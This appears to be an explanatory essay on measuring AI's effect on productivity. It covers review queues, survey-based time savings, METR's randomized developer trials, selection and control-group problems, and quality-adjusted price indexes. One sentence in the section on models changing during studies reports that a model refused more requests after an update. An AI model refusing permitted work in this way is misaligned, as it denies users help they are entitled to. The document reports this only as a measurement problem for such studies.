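When tasks arrive at a rate of 0.5 per hour, AI raises the average wait from 33 to 42 minutes, even though it makes the average task faster. At 0.9 tasks per hour, the team is close to overload without AI, so the time saved matters more and the wait falls from about five hours to three. AI shortens the average wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour.

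AI lengthens the wait before a task starts but shortens the task itself by nine minutes on average. With a task arriving every two hours, the total time from arrival to completion is about 93 minutes with or without AI. The longer wait does not reduce output, because a team that can keep up with its workload completes as many tasks as arrive. Claimants might still notice the wait as worse service, which would not show up in a count of settled claims.

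When a team gets more work than it can handle, AI relieves the team only if checking the AI's draft, plus the expected rework, takes less time than doing the task by hand. How quickly the AI produces the draft does not affect whether this condition is met.

Bartolucci and Vivo also show why busy reviewers may sensibly check less. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so a careful check causes more total delay when the queue is longer. In one example, reviewers approve a draft without checking it if they think it has less than an 11 percent chance of containing an error. When risky drafts become more common, the queue grows and this threshold rises to 33 percent, so reviewers let more errors through just when there are more to catch. These numbers are illustrative and come from a theory, but the decline of human review at the software company is consistent with it.

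### What people do with the time they save

People may also keep the saved time for themselves. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports on a nationally representative survey of 5,512 Korean workers, conducted in May and June 2025 and funded by the Bank of Korea. Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week said it cut their working time by 3.8 percent on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of them saved little or no time. For a typical user, about 70 percent of the saving came from a single task.

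The survey also asked users to rate their current output on a scale where 100 represented their output before AI. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, which is practically zero.

Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gains mainly as leisure on the job. Among users, the share of work time spent on breaks or idle rose by 1.3 percentage points, about half an hour in a 40-hour week. Official labour productivity does not include this gain, since paid breaks count as hours worked, but workers still benefit from it. People who saved more time reported a larger rise in job satisfaction, even after Suh and Oh allowed for changes in output.

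The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Users who saved a lot of time did not report larger output gains than users who saved a little, but average output may still have risen. Users also estimated both figures themselves, and random errors in such estimates push a correlation towards zero. Extra leisure seems to account for less than half of the time saved, so it may be too strong to say that users took the savings "mainly" as leisure.

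Danish records avoid some of these problems because they show what employers paid. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official data on earnings and hours. AI chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their time. Yet the records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

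The Danish workers' recorded hours did not fall. They may still have produced more, since their employers could have kept the benefit without raising pay. The surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were far less capable than they are now. The study is good evidence that small time savings can leave pay and recorded hours unchanged, but it is a poor guide to what today's AI agents do.

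### Work that nobody wanted

A claims office can't settle more claims than people file. If 4,000 arrive each week, faster drafting raises productivity only when staff work fewer hours. They may instead write longer letters and more internal reports, which a measure based on documents would count as extra output.

Software developers have no such fixed limit, but they do need users. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. From mid-2025, the number of new applications rose sharply in the App Store and Chrome Web Store, rose more mildly in Google Play, and hardly changed on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months, which the researchers estimated from ratings or downloads, did not increase in any of the four marketplaces.

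The additional applications may not be very good, or people may need time to find them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, though the share of new applications that fail to reach a modest audience has grown. Their data also leave out software that companies buy or write for their own use, and a program of that kind may be worth a great deal with only 20 users.

The share of code that AI writes is a popular statistic but a poor guide to how much AI raises output. In *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-generated functions (small, self-contained pieces of code) in the work of 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29 percent of Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' code contributions by only 3.6 percent. Much of what AI wrote evidently replaced code that people would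 otherwise have written.

### AI research as a test case

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own tools, and figures are now available for both their research tasks and the results of that research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did an estimated 79 percent of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the work of writing code that runs finished models for users.

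Doubling the agents' success rate does not double the pace of research, because people still have to do the work the agents can't. Thomas Kwa of METR discusses this limit in a 2026 post on researchers at Anthropic. If work other than coding takes half of researchers' time and is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double their output. The formula for the claims office gives the same answer when $s$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 1.

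OpenAI's report lists lines of code changed, research experiments and an index of model capability as outputs. Judging by the GitHub data, lines of code are the measure most likely to exaggerate productivity gains. The capability index comes closest to measuring an AI laboratory's goal of producing better models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used an index of this kind to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone has raised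 the pace by about 80 percent.

Anthropic's figures are the best evidence so far that help with tasks can improve final results. AI research may suit AI unusually well, since researchers rarely run out of experiments to try and can redesign their own tools. Still, the figures count against the view that bottlenecks always absorb most of the gain.

The figures are uncertain, though. METR's estimate from the index alone is 1.9 times, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Measuring productivity would also require dividing the pace of progress by the hours, computing power and money that went into it, which nobody has done. OpenAI's success rates can't supply the missing data, since they come from a different company. No one outside these companies can yet calculate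 how much of a gain in research tasks turns into better models.

### Tasks as an early signal

A defender of task metrics could reply that output figures arrive too late to be useful. By the time an industry's statistics show a gain from one generation of AI, companies are using the next. Randomized experiments on tasks produce results much sooner.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* reports an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, either without AI or with one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. Each year of progress in the models cut the time for a task by about 8 percent. Sector statistics could not measure the effect of a newer model so directly. In the claims office, where drafting now takes 0.15 of the 0.85 hours per claim, a manager could estimate in advance that cutting drafting time by a further 8 percent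 could raise output per hour by at most about 1.4 percent.

The same experiment shows how people can limit the gains from better models. As developers used more computing power to train models, the work the models produced on their own improved, but the work people produced with them did not.

Early measurements can also be too low. If He and colleagues had looked only at the moment developers started using AI, they would have found a gain of 12 percent and missed most of what came later. So no standard discount converts a task gain into an output gain.

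A task metric should be reported with the share of working hours that the task takes up and some measure of what happens at the next step. Both are easy to collect. The claims manager could count the drafts waiting for approval every Friday. If the number keeps growing for a month, the office is heading for a gain of 5 percent rather than 17.6, and the manager can retrain some of the drafting staff long before the annual figures.

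## Comparing with what would have happened without AI

Even if the claims manager counts settled claims instead of drafts, the estimate of AI's effect can be far too high or too low. The tool's effect is the difference between what the staff settle with it and what the same staff would have settled over the same period without it. Economists call the second quantity the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so the manager has to use a substitute, such as last year's figures, the output of colleagues who don't have the tool, or the staff's own guesses.

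### Volunteers who were already faster

Suppose the manager offers the tool to anyone who wants it, and 40 of the 100 staff volunteer. Before the tool arrived, these 40 already settled 1.2 claims an hour and the other 60 about 0.87, which gives the office its average of one. The tool raises the volunteers' output by 5 percent, to 1.26 claims an hour. They now settle 45 percent more than their colleagues, and a manager who reports that gap as the effect of AI overstates it ninefold. The gap has two parts:

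$$\underbrace{1.26 - 0.87}_{\text{observed gap}} = \underbrace{(1.26 - 1.20)}_{\text{effect of the tool}} + \underbrace{(1.20 - 0.87)}_{\text{selection effect}}$$

About 85 percent of it existed before anyone used the tool. The office as a whole settles only 2.4 percent more claims, because most of the staff work as they did before.

Selection can also hide a gain. If the manager had given the tool to 40 struggling employees who settled 0.8 claims an hour, the other 60 would have averaged 1.13. The same 5 percent gain would raise the users' rate to 0.84, and AI would appear to cut productivity by 26 percent.

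Comparing people with their own past removes such lasting differences, but other things also change from one year to the next. Suppose claims became simpler, which made everyone 3 percent faster. The volunteers' output rises by about 8 percent and their colleagues' by 3 percent, and subtracting the second from the first leaves roughly the true 5 percent. This method, called difference in differences, works only if both groups would have changed at the same rate without the tool. If many of the volunteers were new recruits still learning the job, the manager would credit AI with gains that came from learning the job.

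Without a comparison group, the manager would have reported 8 percent. Kwa (2026) starts from a similar before-and-after figure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa infers that coding agents alone more than doubled its researchers' output. The inference holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be and the rise came from AI rather than from something else that changed at a fast-growing company. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

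### Computers, pencils and European firms

Labour economists exposed a similar mistake in the 1990s. In 1993 Alan Krueger found that American workers who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15 percent more than otherwise similar workers who didn't. The obvious interpretation was that computers made people more productive and employers paid them for it.

Four years later, John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke examined German surveys that asked about other tools as well. The extra pay for computer users was about the same in Germany as in the United States. But people who used calculators, telephones or pencils also earned considerably more, and so did people who sat down at work. The pencils didn't cause the higher pay. People who used them tended to have office jobs and the skills that go with them, and the same was probably true of computer users. Computers may still have raised productivity,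 but researchers couldn't tell by how much from the wage gap.

Comparisons between firms that use AI and firms that don't raise the same doubt. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni's paper for the European chambers of commerce, finds a positive and statistically significant relationship between AI adoption and labour productivity. Image recognition and process automation have the strongest links with productivity, and the gain is most visible in marketing and sales. Small and medium-sized firms lag behind larger ones in adopting AI in every country the paper covers, which matters because larger firms are often more productive anyway.

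Colajanni uses a fixed-effects regression, which removes differences that stay the same over time, such as one country's long-standing lead over another. It can't remove the effects of other changes that happen alongside AI adoption. For example, a firm may hire better managers and buy AI in the same year, or buy AI because business is already going well. According to the paper's foreword, firms need skills, investment, data, infrastructure and organisational change to benefit from AI, but all of these can also raise productivity without it. The association is a reason to look for an effect of AI, but a sector benchmark shouldn't use it to estimate the size of that effect.

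### A coin flip for every task

Random assignment addresses selection directly because chance determines where AI is used, regardless of how fast the workers are or how easy the work is. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) used it in METR's first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

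Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. Because the developers defined the tasks first, longer code or jobs split into several could not inflate the result. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

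The developers completed 246 tasks, which took 19 percent longer when they could use AI (METR later rounded this to 20). The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 2 to 39 percent longer. The raw average times differed by more, 34 percent, because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

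$$\log T = \alpha + \beta \, \text{AI} + \delta \log \hat{T} + \varepsilon$$

where $T$ is the time a task took, $\text{AI}$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, $\hat{T}$ is the developer's advance estimate of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The percentage effect is $e^{\beta} - 1$, so 19 percent corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.17.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists and machine learning experts were further off, forecasting cuts of 39 and 38 percent. The developers could estimate which tasks would take longer, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged how AI affected those times.

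Screen recordings suggest that with AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions. AI slowed them down most on tasks they already knew well.

Two possible flaws made little difference to the result. Developers reported their own hours, but the lengths of the recordings gave nearly the same slowdown. Developers also left some tasks unfinished, seven without AI and six with it, but the slowdown was still 21 percent among those who finished everything. They used no AI in about 16 percent of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, so the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, which is somewhat different from the effect of using it.

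The result is good evidence about experienced developers working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, but weak evidence about anyone else or about newer tools. Becker and colleagues also suspected that heavy AI users had not taken part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. One participant said afterwards that this requirement would probably keep them out of a future trial.

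### How much people think they gain

The gap in this trial between what participants believed and what was measured is a problem for any benchmark that uses questionnaires, including civil-service trials in which staff estimate their own time savings. To say how much time AI has saved, people have to guess how long the same work would have taken without it.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, students and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. One possible reason is that people use AI for work that would have taken days by hand but has little value, such as building a dashboard that nobody much needs.

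Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. But subtracting the error found in 2025 from every later survey would be wrong, because the tools and the people are different.

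### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, was larger than the first, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less time for the 47 new developers (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more), but both intervals include zero.

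The refusals to take part came as more developers were using agents that could carry out whole tasks. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some from joining. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI cuts the time by 5 percent on 60 of them and by 60 percent on the other 40, which saves 27 percent overall. If the developer submits only the 60 tasks with the small saving, even a perfectly run experiment will find a saving of 5 percent. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but the trial can't measure the savings on the 40 left out.

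When people abandon tasks after the coin flip, the two groups of tasks are no longer alike. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks without AI were unusually quick, which makes AI look worse. Other developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

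METR believes that the selection of developers and tasks makes its estimates too low, and that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. It considers the trial only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the data. Over the whole sample, AI made tasks 6 percent faster. The gain was 12 percent on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour and 5 percent on the rest, and the developer who gained most was about 25 percent faster. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the top of the sample, which gave a gain of roughly 20 percent. TFD makes clear that this is an exercise rather than a correction. It also isn't an upper limit, because the missing tasks could include some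 with larger savings than any left in the sample, such as a task that takes two hours instead of 20, a saving of 90 percent.

### Which list of tasks to use

Records of AI use have the opposite problem to METR's second trial, because they contain only tasks for which people chose AI. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code in January 2026. METR used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, then compared this with the time each person had spent. Ratios of estimated to actual time ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

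The author regards these figures as a soft upper bound. The records leave out meetings and other work done without AI, so someone who codes four times as fast for half the day is only 2.5 times as productive overall. The language model also gave longer estimates than people did in most of the 34 cases used to check it. Some of the work would never have been done without AI. For one employee, such work made up about 47 percent of the estimated hours in a small sample.

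A separate note by METR (2026) shows that the answer depends on the list of tasks even when every time is correct. An engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day. There are two ways to calculate the gain:

$$\text{old tasks: } \frac{8 \text{ hours without AI}}{6 \text{ hours with AI}} = 1.33 \qquad \text{new tasks: } \frac{12 \text{ hours without AI}}{8 \text{ hours with AI}} = 1.50$$

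The old list leaves out the benefit of doing more of the tasks that AI has made faster. The new list counts the extra pull requests at the hours they would have taken before AI, though the engineer didn't think they were worth that much time. If the engineer divides the day sensibly, the gain in value is between 33 and 50 percent. The range gets wider as AI gets better at particular tasks. In METR's second example, where pull requests used to take five hours and now take one, the range is 67 to 200 percent.

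Anyone who publishes a sector benchmark therefore has to include its task list and the year the list comes from. Otherwise two agencies could measure the same workers correctly and report gains that differ by a factor of three.

### Tasks, workers or whole offices

Experimenters can randomize AI access by task, by worker or by whole workplace. Randomizing by task gives the most precise estimate for a small group, because each person's work with AI can be compared with their own work without it. But it measures tasks one at a time, and much of the benefit of recent tools may come from running several agents at once. The METR employee with the largest estimated time savings had more than two agents running on average. Randomizing by task also can't show what happens when people reorganize their whole week around AI.

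If the claims manager randomizes people instead, 50 get the tool and 50 don't. Nobody can then hold back individual tasks, but differences between people blur the result. Suppose output per person has a standard deviation of 0.25 claims an hour. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is

$$0.25 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{50} + \frac{1}{50}} = 0.05$$

If the true gain were 0.05 claims an hour, or 5 percent, the 95 percent interval would typically run from about −5 to +15 percent, so the manager could not tell whether the tool had worked. Recording everyone's output for a few months beforehand would narrow the interval, because past output predicts much of the difference between people.

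Colleagues also affect one another. If users pass their best letters on to the control group, the measured gain will be too small. It can be far too large if the two groups compete for the same approvers. In the version of the office where the tool could raise output by 17.6 percent but the approvers can handle only 4,200 claims a week, the 50 users prepare about 2,350 claims and the other 50 prepare 2,000. If the approvers take the same share from each group, they approve about 2,270 and 1,930, so part of the users' gain comes from displacing their colleagues' claims. The experiment shows a gain of 17.6 percent, while the office's output has risen by only 5 percent.

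An insurer with 60 branches could avoid this by randomly choosing which branches use AI. A branch's total output would reflect crowded approvals, shared letters and reorganised work. But the experiment would have 60 units instead of several thousand, so the effect would have to be larger or the trial longer for the insurer to detect it. Even then, the measured gain would include any customers won from rival insurers.

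Firms often give a new tool to some employees before others, which lets researchers compare the two groups. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond measured the 14 percent gain among customer service agents this way, studying more than 5,000 agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant gradually. They compared the change in issues resolved per hour among agents who had just received the assistant with the change among agents who didn't have it yet. Novices gained most and the most experienced agents hardly at all, which fits METR's finding that early AI tools were least helpful to developers working on familiar tasks.

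A rollout still gives a reliable estimate only if the order of access is unrelated to how people's performance would have changed without the tool. If managers start with a team that has just finished its training, the estimate will be too high. Once everyone has the tool, there is no comparison group left, so a rollout can't be used to measure effects that take years to develop.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, applied the same idea to 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They found higher coding productivity but a smaller effect on software output, partly because code review became a bottleneck. The study covers far more workplaces than any experiment has. But the firms chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the extra code may reflect a busy period rather than the tools, as with the GitHub data.

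### Models that change during the study

Uplift studies, the subject of NIST's draft guidance, have practical problems that drug trials rarely face. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies, in fields from biosecurity to education. The median study had 110 participants.

The most unusual problem is that the AI model being tested can change without notice. One researcher found that a model refused more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison with the control group stays fair, but the result combines the effects of two versions. If it reaches some participants earlier, people in the AI group will be using different versions at the same time.

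Control groups are hard to keep away from AI because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, whereas a patient in a drug trial can't easily get the drug elsewhere. In the claims office, if a fifth of the control group secretly uses the tool, a true gain of 5 percent will be measured as about 4 percent. Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers who suggested laptops with restricted access, separate schedules for the two groups, and an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to cheating without losing their pay.

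Studies differ in what they let the control group use, and the right choice isn't obvious. Some allow only a web search, while others provide a human expert or older software. Programmers had automatic code completion long before they had AI assistants, so "without AI" can mean a plain text editor or the tools people used the year before. If a benchmark doesn't specify what the control group uses, giving that group worse tools can make the reported gain larger.

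Participants also know whether they have AI, and may work harder or give up sooner because of what they expect from it. Six months later, people will have had more practice with AI, so repeating the study with the same model could give a different result. The people a study recruits may differ from the people it is meant to learn about. One researcher interested in lawyers had to use law students because lawyers' time was too expensive.

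### An older model as the control

METR listed six ways to continue after its second trial. It could run shorter and better-paid experiments, observe developers at work, write better questionnaires, or test what agents can do alone. It could also randomize developers instead of tasks, which would stop them from holding back individual tasks but might discourage even more of them from taking part. Finally, it could assign everyone the same task, so that nobody could choose what to submit.

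METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot of the fixed-task design that also removed the need for anyone to work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program that trains a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

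This removes much of the reason to refuse, and it compares what people achieved as well as how long they took. But the result measures only the difference between one model and the next, not the whole effect of AI. It also comes from a single task whose result is easy to test, and the ratio might be very different for a slow legal dispute.

Researchers could link several such steps into a chain, much as statisticians link price indexes from year to year. If one model doubles people's speed and the next makes them 1.8 times as fast again, people using the second model work 3.6 times as fast as they would without AI, provided that both comparisons use the same kind of task and similar people. Errors in each comparison would multiply as well. The first comparison would still require people who are willing to work without AI, and every later one would require access to the older model. Paskov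 and colleagues propose that AI companies guarantee researchers access to fixed versions of their models for as long as a study lasts. For a chain, that guarantee would have to last until the next model had been tested too.

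## Adjusting output for quality

A well-run experiment can measure how many more claims staff settle because of an AI tool, but not whether each settlement is still worth as much as before. Statisticians face the same problem whenever a product changes from one year to the next, and they usually handle it by adjusting the deflator, the price index used to remove the effect of price changes from output figures.

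### How an error in the deflator reaches output

Sales are price times quantity, and statisticians know most industries' sales fairly well. Every point of sales growth that they attribute to prices is therefore a point that they don't attribute to output. Suppose sales grow by 5 percent and prices, after allowing for better quality, rise by 1 percent. A deflator that misses the improvement rises by 3 percent:

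$$\text{correct deflator: } 5\% - 1\% = 4\% \text{ real growth}$$

$$\text{flawed deflator: } 5\% - 3\% = 2\% \text{ real growth}$$

The error in output is equal and opposite to the error in the deflator. Subtraction works only for small changes, so statisticians have to divide when changes are large.

Computers are an example of very large changes in quality. Wasshausen and Moulton (2006) explain in *The Role of Hedonic Methods in Measuring Real GDP* that the agency that compiles US GDP had no acceptable price index for computers before 1985. It used a deflator equal to 1 in every year, as if computer prices never changed. The index that replaced it falls by an average of 16.9 percent a year between 1959 and 2005. If businesses spend the same amount on computers two years in a row, real investment doesn't grow under the old deflator but grows by 1/0.831 − 1, or 20 percent, under the new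 one.

Critics objected that the agency had adjusted the prices of computers for quality but not those of the chips inside them, which distorted the value added of computer makers. The agency began adjusting chip prices in 1996. AI services will raise the same difficulty, because one industry produces them and another uses them as inputs.

These adjustments have little effect on GDP as a whole. From 2001 to 2005, the average price of a personal computer fell by 4.9 percent a year before adjustment and 16.4 percent after. But computers made up only about 0.8 percent of GDP, so Wasshausen and Moulton put the effect on GDP growth at less than 0.1 percentage points a year. In a benchmark for a single sector, an error as large as that price gap would not be diluted by the rest of the economy.

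### Matched models

The simplest way to hold quality constant is to follow the price of one unchanged product. A price collector records the price of a particular model in a particular shop, then records it again a month later. A price index averages many such changes.

Comparing the price of the same model over time works only until that model disappears. *At What Price?* (2002), the National Research Council's review of US price indexes, reports that about 30 percent of the items meant to stay in the consumer price index (CPI) needed replacing each year. *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's* (Pakes, 2003) reports a share of about 85 percent for personal computers. Shops tend to drop the models that newer products have made obsolete, and these are also the models that have lost the most value.

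Suppose a shop sells two computers for $1,000 each, and then a faster machine comes out. One of the old models still sells for $1,000, and the shop stops stocking the other, which would now fetch only $700. The matched-model index shows no change in price, although the two old models have lost 15 percent of their value on average. The same kind of selection effect occurred in METR's second trial, where some developers held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

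In Pakes's data for 1995 to 1999, matched-model price indexes for personal computers hardly changed, while an index that also estimated prices for models no longer on the market fell by 15 to 19 percent a year.

Matched models can do much better with good data, though. Wasshausen and Moulton cite studies using frequent and very detailed prices, in which the two methods differed by about two percentage points for desktop and notebook computers and by 0.2 points for microprocessors. Collecting prices often enough captures most of a model's price decline before it goes off sale.

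Matched-model indexes can also understate inflation. When a new model replaces an old one, statisticians often assume that its underlying price has moved in line with the models that stayed on the market, and they attribute the rest of the price difference to quality. But manufacturers may wait until they release a new model to raise prices. If prices changed only when new models replaced old ones, such an index would never show inflation.

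### Hedonic regression

Instead of looking for an identical product, statisticians can estimate how much each feature adds to the price and correct for the features that have changed. They call this hedonic regression. In its simplest form the equation is

$$P_i = a + b_1 X_{1i} + b_2 X_{2i} + \dots + b_k X_{ki} + u_i$$

where $P_i$ is the price of model $i$, each $X$ is one of its characteristics, each $b$ is the estimated price of one unit of that characteristic, and $u_i$ is whatever the characteristics leave unexplained.

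The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index* (2011) gives an example based on 2,022 desktop computers from manufacturers' websites. The coefficient on memory is 25.77. This means that an extra gigabyte went with a price $25.77 higher among computers that were alike in every other listed respect. Suppose a manufacturer increases the memory of a $1,000 computer from 2.5 to 4 gigabytes and leaves the price alone. The extra memory is worth 1.5 × $25.77, or $38.66, so the adjusted price change is

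$$\frac{1{,}000 - 38.66}{1{,}000} - 1 \approx -3.9\%$$

The correction can be far larger. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI*, a 42-inch plasma television at $1,250 replaces a 27-inch tube set at $250. The regression implies that the plasma set would have cost $1,345 in the previous period, so the adjustment turns a 400 percent price rise into a 7.1 percent fall.

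Pakes argues that because prices include a profit margin that depends on the competition, the coefficient on memory doesn't measure what memory is worth to buyers or what it costs to make. A rival's new machine can change the coefficient even though a gigabyte is as useful as before. He thinks the regression can still correct a price index, as long as statisticians re-estimate it as the market changes.

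The regression also can't adjust for unlisted features. In the desktop example, one company's computers cost $805 less than expected from their listed features. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suggests that such gaps may reflect reputation, loyal customers and marketing. Reliability would count as quality, but it is hard to say whether a well-advertised name should.

Hedonic methods raised measured inflation for clothing, rents and video recorders, despite their reputation for always making inflation look lower and output higher. In the second half of 1999, the prices of replacement video recorders fell at an annual rate of 7.4 percent under the standard method and 2.2 percent under the hedonic one.

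### Pricing an outcome

The National Research Council uses the example of a new fuel to show that quality adjustment becomes easy once one has found the right unit. Drivers want miles rather than gallons, so if the fuel costs the same per gallon but takes a car 25 percent further, the price of a mile has fallen by 20 percent.

In medicine, the natural unit is better health. Cutler, McClellan and colleagues (1998), in *Are Medical Prices Declining?*, tried this for heart attacks. Hedonic regression was no use to them, because insured patients rarely pay the full price of a treatment and so the price is a poor guide to its value. Their working paper, Cutler, McClellan and colleagues (1996), combines the itemised bills of one teaching hospital from 1983 to 1994 with Medicare records of about 230,000 elderly patients a year from 1984 to 1991. It compares several indexes:

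| What the index prices | Annual change, relative to general inflation |
|---|---|
| A fixed set of hospital services at list prices, as in the CPI | +3.3% |
| The services patients actually received, updated every year | +0.7% |
| A whole treatment, such as bypass surgery, at Medicare's rates | +0.6% |
| The outcome: length of life after a heart attack | −1.1% |

Much of the difference between the first two indexes comes from hospital rooms. The price of a day in hospital rose by 60 percent over the period, but the average stay became 36 percent shorter, so the typical patient's room bill rose by only about 2 percent (1.60 × 0.64 ≈ 1.02). An index based on the price of a single day doesn't account for the shorter stays.

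The outcome index requires a dollar value for longer life. Between 1984 and 1991, life expectancy after a heart attack rose by eight months, from five years and two months to five years and ten months. Cutler and colleagues value a year of life at $25,000, after subtracting ordinary living costs. With future years discounted, the eight months are worth roughly $14,600. Hospital spending in the year after the attack rose by $3,600, which leaves a net gain of about $11,000 per patient. Cutler and colleagues divide this gain by $110,000, roughly what an elderly patient would otherwise consume over the rest of their life, and find that the index fell by about 1 percent a year.

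The conventional index and the outcome index differ by 4.4 percentage points a year. If statisticians deflated the same spending with each index, real output after ten years would be about 55 percent higher with the outcome index. However, about 60 percent of the gap comes from recording what patients received and what payers paid, which can be done without putting a value on life.

The 1.1 percent also depends on the denominator. Cutler and colleagues were measuring the change in the cost of living for heart patients, so they compared the gain with everything those patients consume. The same $11,000 would be a much larger percentage of the hospital bill alone. Anyone who uses the method to measure hospitals' output has to choose a denominator suited to that purpose.

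Hospitals also may not have caused the whole improvement. Patients may have smoked less or received better treatment for diabetes. Life expectancy for all elderly people rose by four months over the same years, and subtracting this trend reduces the net gain to about $5,000. An outcome measure therefore needs its own counterfactual, in addition to the one for AI.

### Correct settlements

Before it had the AI tool, the claims office settled 4,000 claims a week and got 5 percent of them wrong. It now settles 4,200 in the same number of hours and gets 8 percent wrong. The number of correct settlements has hardly changed:

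$$4{,}000 \times 0.95 = 3{,}800 \qquad\qquad 4{,}200 \times 0.92 = 3{,}864$$

Output per hour has risen by 1.7 percent instead of 5. Each week the office gets 64 more claims right and 136 more wrong.

Counting only correct settlements gives a wrong one a value of zero, which is a choice. If most errors are slightly mistaken amounts, a wrong settlement may be worth half as much as a correct one. If errors lead to lawsuits, it may do as much harm as a correct settlement does good:

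| Value of a wrong settlement, compared with a correct one | Output before | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (errors ignored) | 4,000 | 4,200 | +5.0% |
| 0.5 | 3,900 | 4,032 | +3.4% |
| 0 | 3,800 | 3,864 | +1.7% |
| −1 | 3,600 | 3,528 | −2.0% |

Faster settlement could push the adjustment the other way. If the average claimant now waits 20 days instead of 30, and this makes a correct settlement worth 5 percent more, output is 3,864 × 1.05, or about 4,057. That is 6.8 percent above the old level, a larger gain than the simple count shows. But 5 percent is a lot for ten days, since at an interest rate of 12 percent a year, receiving money ten days sooner is worth only 0.3 percent of the payment. The rest would have to come from other benefits, such as a family being able to repair its roof before winter.

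The error rates are uncertain too, because the office can count its settlements exactly but can only estimate how many are correct. If the manager audits 1,000 randomly chosen files from each period, the 95 percent interval around the 1.7 percent gain runs from about −0.7 to +4.0 percent.

### Three hard cases

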